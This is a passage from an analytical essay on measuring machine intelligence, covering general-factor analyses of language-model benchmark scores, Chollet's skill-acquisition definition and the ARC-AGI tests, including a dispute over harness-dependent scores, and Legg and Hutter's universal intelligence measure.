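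The 64% is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few for a statistical test. If four models had completely random scores on four tests, the first component would still explain around 60% of the variance on average. The fall from 92% to 80% rests on 15 models and might be real, but it could also arise because newer models get nearly everything right on the older benchmarks. When scores are bunched near the top, faulty questions and luck account for more of the remaining differences, and the correlations drop even if the models are no more specialised than before. Zhu's larger and more recent sample shows no sign of a collapse.

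Krakauer also finds that once he subtracts the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. However, the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off. If five tests have about equal weight in the first component, each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own level on one test has to be below it on others. The average correlation between the leftover scores is then about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Models that are above their own level on competition mathematics tend to be above it on graduate science too, and the same is true of school arithmetic and programming.

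Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors there are. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, and that Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60. Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Researchers commonly keep a factor only if it is larger than those that random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. These random factors shrink as the number of models grows, so researchers tend to keep smaller factors in larger studies.

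Testing many models does not automatically produce a dominant factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, so the analysis needed three. A model's strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to its truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01), and one benchmark that penalises excessive refusal correlated negatively with the others in its group. These benchmarks measure how models behave more than what they can do, so the result doesn't contradict the studies of ability.

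### Why the scores go together

Spearman thought the scores correlate because they have a common cause. He imagined a kind of mental energy that every task draws on, and later psychologists have suggested processing speed or a particular brain network. The equivalent for a language model might be an all-purpose reasoning procedure that it learns in training and applies to both algebra and law.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on different tests can correlate without a general ability. Suppose that performance depends on 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and that each test uses 700 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 490 skills, so their scores will correlate at 490/700, or 0.7. With twelve such tests, the first principal component would account for 73% of the variance, even though the example includes no general ability. Thomson's account seems quite plausible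 for language models, since nearly every written test requires a model to parse English, follow instructions and keep track of the question.

Another possibility is mutual reinforcement, in which separate abilities help each other grow, as in the modern defence of Boring's definition. Someone who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, and the mathematics then helps with physics. Something similar could happen while a model trains, but correlations between test scores alone can't show whether it does.

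Some explanations for correlated scores apply only to machines. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model with a better collection may improve at everything the internet covers. Krakauer adds that companies know which benchmarks people will judge them by and work to raise those scores. If a company with a large budget works on all the famous benchmarks and a company with a small budget works on none, the scores will correlate even if each improvement took separate work. Models also differ greatly in size, and newer ones are better than older ones at nearly everything. Size and release date are the easiest explanations to test because they are often on record.

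### Size and release date

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined model size in a much larger sample of 4,395 models, using their scores on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the tests' shared variance. A model's number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training, explained about 47% of the differences in this factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is merely a stand-in for size that earlier researchers mistook for an ability.

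His own figures seem to support a weaker conclusion. If size accounts for 47% of the factor, it leaves 53% unexplained. When he removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between the tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level psychologists find in people. If size were the whole explanation, it should have fallen to around zero.

Kearns proposes an alternative model in which size influences several distinct capabilities, and these produce the test scores, with some error. The model also allows accuracy to rise along an S-shaped curve as capability increases, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. In this model the dominant factor disappears, and three main factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, judgements about meaning (such as spotting sarcasm), and keeping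 track of something over many steps.

But he also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and without size, and its factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve apparently split the dominant factor, and adding size hardly changed the split. A straight-line analysis of scores that follow curves can go wrong in either direction. All three new factors also rise with size, so they are probably correlated with one another.

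Predicting new scores is a better test than fitting old ones, since a more flexible statistical model can always be made to fit old data. Kearns hid one kind of puzzle at a time, estimated each AI model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of AI models on the hidden puzzle to predict the scores of the top 20%. His method's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for principal components (the rival method) and 3.561 for size alone. His method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 puzzles, but a difference that large could easily be luck (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap in average error between the two comes from a single puzzle, in which the AI model uses a list of the day's events to work out when somebody could have done something. But both methods that used the other test scores predicted far better than size alone, which would be odd if those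 scores reflected little except size.

Release date has a similar effect. When Krakauer removed the upward trend over time from his five benchmarks, the share of the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made the same kind of adjustment because companies now seldom publish the size of their best models. Release date accounted for about half of the differences in Zhu's leading factor. Removing it lowered that factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. (Zhu had committed beforehand to a threshold of 15 points, and so reported this as a failed prediction.)

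Whether to adjust for size or date depends on the claim, however. Older children do better than younger children on almost every test, and a psychologist who wants to know whether abilities go together among ten-year-olds is right to adjust for age. But a fifteen-year-old's advantage over a five-year-old is real even though age explains it. Similarly, if making a model bigger improves its reasoning, adjusting for size removes some of the difference in reasoning. The claim that this year's models are better across the board than those of 2023 needs no adjustment. Testing whether a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its size and date will also be unusually good at law does require one, and the correlations that remain after adjusting are moderate.

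### Differences between models and parts inside a model

Expensive laptops tend to have faster processors, more memory and sharper screens than cheap ones. Across all the laptops in a shop, these features would correlate, and factor analysis would extract a strong general factor that mostly reflects price. But no component of a laptop corresponds to that factor, and breaking the screen doesn't slow the processor.

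The same could be true of AI. Suppose every developer built a system from two separate programs, one for arithmetic and one for translation, and spent half the budget on each. Systems with bigger budgets would be better at both, so the two abilities would correlate almost perfectly across systems, even though the programs were unrelated. A factor analysis describes how systems differ from one another. If all but one of them were deleted, nobody could calculate the factor, but the remaining system's abilities would be unchanged.

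Factor analysis can miss a shared ability as well as suggest one that isn't there. If every model had the same reasoning procedure and it worked equally well in all of them, it would contribute nothing to the differences between their scores, so no factor would reflect it.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical dimension, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes test scores to correlate. People who accept Thomson's theory or mutual reinforcement believe in psychometric g but not psychological g. Nearly all the evidence from language models so far concerns psychometric g.

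To find out whether a single model's abilities share machinery, researchers need to change something in the model and see what else changes. They could train it further on only mathematics, then test it on mathematics, law and translation. Improvement in all three would be some evidence of shared machinery, while improvement in mathematics alone would suggest that the abilities are more separate. They could also disable parts of the network and see which abilities suffer, as in Hanson's example of a drug that disables many of a person's abilities at once. Kearns recommends such experiments because his own data can't show what causes what.

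Even a shared mechanism might not count as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" instead of "artificial general intelligence", because the models may be showing what they have already learned rather than an ability to deal with new problems. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly argues that skill is not the same as intelligence.

### What would refute a general ability

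The answer depends on how strong the claim is. *AI Cartography* (2026) formally models two extreme positions. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability, and scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated. In the other, a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. The studies of ability are clearly inconsistent with the first position.

The second claim also looks false if taken strictly. Ilić and Gignac's data fail Spearman's check by a wide margin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but says that one number can't describe them fully. It cites an analysis in which Burnham found a second component, a pattern of being strong at programming but weaker at mathematics and at interpreting images. The pattern is nicknamed "Claudiness" because models in Anthropic's Claude family often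 show it.

But the second component may be too small to matter much in practice. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others, using either one general factor or three factors. For the benchmarks that imitate paid work, three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1. The improvement was real but small, and with prediction methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better.

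A more moderate claim is that one large dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, with some smaller dimensions accounting for the rest. This claim fits the evidence best, but it would be undermined if two broad, independently chosen sets of tests ranked the same models very differently. In people, general factors from different sets of tests correlate at over 0.95. The closest comparison for language models comes from Haznitrama and colleagues, who adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, covering abstract patterns, working memory and the ability to switch rules. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of ordinary benchmarks. This is some support for a general ability, although the correlation is based on only ten models.

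Scores on one part of their test had a much weaker correlation with the benchmark average, at just 0.09. This part used picture puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, where the solver works out which shape completes a pattern. Psychologists regard these puzzles as among the best measures of general intelligence in people, so a true correlation near zero would seriously weaken the view that models have the same kind of general ability. But the test covered ten models or fewer, so the true figure could be anywhere from clearly negative to nearly 0.7. The models may also have had trouble seeing the pictures rather than working out the pattern, since they did better when the puzzles were in text, while people found the text version harder.

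It matters who picks the tests, because it is easy to find a general factor by collecting tests that resemble each other. Before their analysis, Ilić and Gignac dropped some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test. Psychologists normally do this when building a test, but it removes some of the evidence that could have counted against a positive manifold. A fairer trial would let sceptics choose half the tests in advance, keep every question that isn't faulty, and compare models of similar size and age. It would also need many models. With only 30, two unrelated tests will show a correlation of at least 0.2, positive or negative, more than a quarter of the time. With 100, that happens about one time in twenty.

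## Is intelligence the efficiency with which new skills are learned?

Even if models' scores on different tests are correlated, the scores don't show how a model achieved them. It may have worked out unfamiliar problems, or its developers may have trained it on millions of similar ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that only solving unfamiliar problems is a sign of intelligence, and proposes measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

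### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by adding training data or building in knowledge of the task, without necessarily making the system better at anything else. Playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with an ability that also works for other things. That inference fails for a chess program, whose skill Chollet attributes to the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it.

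He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He claims only that this definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition. Carnap thought people should judge a replacement for a vague concept in roughly this way, by its usefulness.

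The definition sometimes differs from ordinary usage. A doctor who recognises a rare disease at once because she has seen it many times shows little intelligence under this definition, though most people would call the diagnosis intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

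### The parts of the formula

In outline, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence, and the total is an average over all the tasks in some chosen range. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, so it works like the weights in Dhar and colleagues' task distribution. A system that learns the task on only some of its training runs gets credit only for those.

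Chollet measures the last three quantities as information. He starts from the shortest computer program that would do the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, as a fraction of the program's length. Information counts again if the system fails to absorb it and has to receive it again.

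Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of a task's solution that is still missing after combining what the system started with and the simplest program that gets every practice example right. Suppose the practice examples are two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 later turns out to be true as well, the rule fails, so the task required more than the simplest rule that fits the practice examples.

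Now suppose that the shortest program for playing a new card game well is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B each start with 100 of those bits. They practise on the same games, which contain another 300. A absorbs this information the first time, while B absorbs nothing until its third time through, so the 300 bits count three times. Both systems have to fill in the remaining 600 bits for themselves, and both end up winning 80% of their games. The developers of system C simply wrote the whole program into it. If each system's skill is the fraction of games it wins, and the value of the task is 1, the formula gives:

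| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Games won | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 80% | 1.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.48 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A test of skill alone would put C first and the other two level.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. To compare two systems in practice, Chollet advises choosing tasks that both can learn, setting a target level of skill, making sure the systems start with similar knowledge, and seeing which needs less experience to reach that level.

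### From puzzles to games

He also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids. A different unstated rule for each puzzle turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red block. The solver then has three attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which they think people are born with, such as a grasp of small numbers, basic geometry and the fact that objects persist.

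ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved roughly 20% of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force search over combinations of handwritten operations. The best contest entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, then made the breakthrough.

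The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. By July 2026, within 16 months of ARC-AGI-2's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored over 90% on both versions (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. An AI model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning. It has to find out by experiment and then use what it has learned on harder levels. Chollet said in 2019 that it might be better to score solvers by how much feedback they needed before they could reliably get the answer right,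 and ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to doing this than his original test did.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. A typical person may not complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

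### The scoring rule

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, let h be the number of actions in the human baseline and a the number that the AI system took. The baseline is the upper median among the people who completed the level, so if four or five did, it is the third best. The system's score on level l is

S(l) = min(1.15, h/a)²,

or 0 if it didn't complete the level. Later levels count for more: level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on. If a game has n levels and the system completes the first k, its score for the game is the smaller of

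(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and

(1·S(1) + 2·S(2) + … + n·S(n)) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The final score is the average over all the games.

For example, a game might have five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. (Real games are usually longer; *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games.) If a system completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck, its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. Its score for the game is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1875)/15, or about 11%. Because it completed only three levels, it couldn't have scored more than 6/15, or 40%, at any speed.

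Squaring the ratio makes wasted actions expensive, so that trying everything at random doesn't pay. To save money, the foundation also stops a system that takes five times the human median on a level. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula allows a level score of up to 1.32, though the foundation's own explanation gives the maximum as 115%.)

The foundation changed the rule soon after launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was originally the second-best human player, and beating it earned no bonus. Between the March and April versions, the published score rose from 0.25% to 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and fell from 0.26% to 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This reversed their order, so the ranking of models below 1% meant very little.

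This rule covers only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula. It uses the number of actions as a stand-in for experience, and relies on the design of the games to account for prior knowledge and generalisation difficulty. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking isn't penalised. Players also use some actions to carry out a plan after they have understood the game, so the score isn't purely a measure of learning.

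### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games, which it keeps hidden but has to send to companies' servers to test their models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises the earlier part of a long game, using features that OpenAI built for its own products.

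| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. This is odd if the adapter helps mainly by preserving reasoning, since "none" should leave little to preserve. Perhaps the summaries of earlier play matter more, or "none" doesn't turn off everything it seems to. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same pair of scores at the end of October.

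The dispute over harnesses had started in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

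The foundation kept the harness simple because engineers can put their own understanding of the games into the software, and the score then partly reflects the engineers' intelligence. In one of the foundation's early trials, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the foundation had asked researchers to build the harnesses around three other games, so this one seems to have helped greatly with at least one game it wasn't designed for.

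According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings available to every customer. He accepted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". The adapter seems to meet his condition, because OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool.

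Chollet's definition gives a reason to treat the harness as part of the system. He describes an intelligent system as having an internal state, a procedure for producing a way to do the task, and a procedure for updating the state after feedback. Astra's parameters don't change while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to be kept in the notes, reasoning and history that the harness passes to the next turn. Replacing the harness therefore changes how the system learns, which is what the test measures, so the 99.9% score belongs to Astra and its harness together.

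It is less clear which harness is fairer for comparing models with people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published before the games came out, listed memory among the abilities the games would require, so software that manages a model's memory supplies part of what the games test. But people remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning after each move puts the model at a disadvantage.

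The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits its launch coverage did, mixes the two. On broadly similar simple harnesses, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for less than two months. It also matters which games a score comes from. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Opus 5 with Strands' own harness, against an official 30.16%. But the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so only scores on hidden games are worth much.

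### Knowledge picked up from the internet

Applying Chollet's formula to a language model requires knowing how much of the solution to each game the model already contained. Chollet considered it "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully. He also said that AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it. A strict reading of this rule excludes every model trained on a large part of the internet.

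Designers can instead look for tasks on which the extra knowledge is useless. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, this worked less well than they had hoped. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that solving a new one required little adaptation. Developers can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times.

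A system can also do well on ARC-AGI-1 without being useful for anything else, so Chollet's complaint about chess programs applies to his own test too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which the company trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. Cognizant reports that the model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

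The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made it harder to gain an advantage from practice. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and resemblances to existing games, and designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. This test is a rough, workable version of the comparison between programs in Chollet's formula, but it compares games with each other, not with everything a model has seen.

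Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the foundation studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as *Tetris* and *Breakout*, then wasted actions following the wrong rules. Chollet's measure counts only knowledge that helps with the solution, so it has no term for knowledge that misleads.

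So prior knowledge in these models can't be measured the way the formula requires. A cruder approach is to compare a model's scores on games that closely resemble its training material with its scores on games that don't. A large gap would suggest that the model relies on prior knowledge. But outsiders usually can't see what a company trained its model on, including whether the training material contained thousands of imitation ARC games.

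### What solving the test shows

There is fairly good evidence that Astra learned the games. The games were hidden, and ARC Prize reports that with the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It also wrote itself notes in an invented shorthand, recording where objects were, how the controls affected them and what to do next. A system that only recalled old solutions would have had little use for such notes.

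It was less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one completed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) similarly found that systems with about the same accuracy on ARC tests could differ more than 1,000-fold in cost-efficiency. Chollet says that evaluators could also count computing time, energy or risk, so anyone who claims that a system "learns more efficiently" has to specify the resource.

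GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on the first two versions of ARC-AGI and 7.8% on the third. The fall should have been smaller if the first two still measured a general ability to learn new skills. The harness caused part of the fall, but even with better memory the model scored 38.3% on the easier public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. High scores on the older versions had apparently become poor evidence of how well a model would handle a new format, and the same may happen to ARC-AGI-3. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that tests in this family measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence.

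Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet established whether ARC scores predict success at anything else. The foundation argues that ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, before they became so useful for programming, but this is one case, described in hindsight. A better test would be to give Astra a new kind of task, written by people unconnected with the ARC series, and see whether it still learns with about as much practice as a person needs.

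ARC Prize calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It also says it made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

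ARC's makers made mixed commitments in advance about what success on the benchmark would mean. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a human-level ARC solver would be able to learn a wide range of ordinary human tasks from a few demonstrations, but said this was speculative and might prove completely wrong. The foundation's April 2026 paper precisely defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human action efficiency on hidden games seen for the first time. But it omits the warning about AGI and presents the official leaderboard as a way for the public to sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence.

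The warning is reasonable, since doing well at 55 games can't show that a system could learn every skill a human can. But it makes the test one-sided, because a low score counts as evidence of a gap between AI and people, while a high score doesn't show that the gap has closed. The foundation describes the gap as a moving target that requires new tests as AI improves. People could then keep claiming that AI falls short of human learning however many tests it solves, unless someone says when the series should stop. Each version is supposed to be easy for people and hard for AI, so an obvious stopping point would be when designers seriously try to build another and fail.

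The foundation did make one falsifiable prediction. Before launch, it expected that AI systems would need substantially more actions than people even when they solved a game, so action efficiency would still distinguish the two. Astra's results contradicted this within six months, and ARC Prize itself reported the failure.

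## Can success across many environments be summed into one number?

Chollet's measure averages over a range of tasks that somebody has to choose. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid that choice by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They started from their summary of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part mathematically. They wanted a scale that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots, which ruled out IQ because it only places a person relative to other people.

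### Agents, environments and rewards

In this framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward (a number from 0 to 1), and the agent chooses its next action. Legg and Hutter use rewards, much as dog trainers use food, because they can't assume that every agent understands language.

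In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins each round. The player guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins nearly always land heads, a good player will notice after a few rounds and switch to guessing two. The total reward therefore depends partly on how quickly the player learns.

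Which agent scores higher also depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want the ranking to depend on a chosen discount rate, so instead of discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, they admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. They write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so V lies between 0 and 1.

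### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight without the total becoming infinite. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence gives each one a weight that depends on its complexity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all the environments μ.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, whereas a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

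Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. Yet 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that people already regard using Occam's razor as part of intelligence. They therefore want a measure that, on average, rewards agents for using it well.

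Because success is measured on average, an intelligent choice can still turn out badly in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to a $10 note and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note, and this goes on for twelve rounds. In the thirteenth, he shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but Legg and Hutter still think yes was the intelligent answer.

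*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal does seem to leave a gap in the argument, because someone can sensibly try the simplest explanation first without thinking that success in simple worlds matters most.

The weights strongly affect which abilities count. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. They rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after each observation, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

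Their other comparisons are also plausible. An agent that remembers its last two moves should beat the basic agent, for example in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent does the opposite of what it did last time. An agent that also looks two steps ahead should do better still. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom.

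AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It first assigns each environment a probability equal to its weight in the formula, revises these probabilities as it gains experience, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice often hardly matters, because any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program. If the translator is 100 bits long, changing machines adds at most 100 bits to the complexity of anything, which is negligible for a file of a billion bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that, similarly, changing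 the machine changes the number of prediction mistakes only by a constant.

This protection fails for universal intelligence because a few bits of complexity can change the weights a lot. Suppose there are only two environments. On one reference machine, the first takes 1 bit to describe and the second takes 3, which gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are swapped, so the weights are too.

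| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |

The agents behave identically in both cases, but A is more intelligent under the first machine and B is more intelligent under the second. A change smaller than a full swap can also reverse the order. A leads only when the first environment has more than 2.25 times the weight of the second, so shortening the second environment's description by one bit puts B ahead, by 0.5 to 0.475.

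Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine could reorder agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect has almost no limit without such a restriction. In one of their constructions, 99.9% of the weight is on a single environment where the agent's first action leads either to the maximum reward for ever or to no reward for ever. An agent that happens to choose the right first action scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. An evaluator can give AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, a score close to zero by picking a machine on which its first action is the wrong one. Any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, scores very close to the maximum under some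 choice of machine.

The rigged machine doesn't have to differ much from an ordinary one by the usual standard. Reserving 99.9% of the weight for one environment leaves 0.1% for all the others, which is the same as making the description of each one about 10 bits longer, a trivial change in file compression.

The machine also affects how AIXI behaves, because it determines AIXI's starting probabilities. Leike and Hutter describe versions of AIXI that start by assigning a very high probability to the claim that departing from some fixed routine would end all reward for ever. Such a version never departs from the routine, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. It would stick to a routine that predicts one binary digit in three correctly, even though tossing a coin would get half of them right.

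These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory test for a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring the machine to be simple relative to some other machine still leaves the problem of choosing that other machine.

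Some weighting of environments is unavoidable when comparing agents, as it is when people average benchmark scores. A rule without weights could count one agent as better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than any other under this rule. For any two agents that act differently at some point, one computable environment rewards the first forever after that point and gives the second nothing, and another does the reverse.

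The result is less serious in practice than it sounds. An evaluator can fix the measure by naming a simple machine in advance, and Legg and Hutter report that natural choices of machine made little difference to the ranking of their simple agents. The choice of machine is most likely to change the ranking when each agent is better at something, as A and B are, and this is true of most interesting comparisons between AI systems.

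### A measure that nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly because, like Chollet's formula, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. Legg and Hutter reply that they were defining intelligence, and that testing for it is a separate task. They compare it to randomness, where mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although in practice people can check for only some of them. If a random sequence were defined as one that passes a fixed list of checks, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

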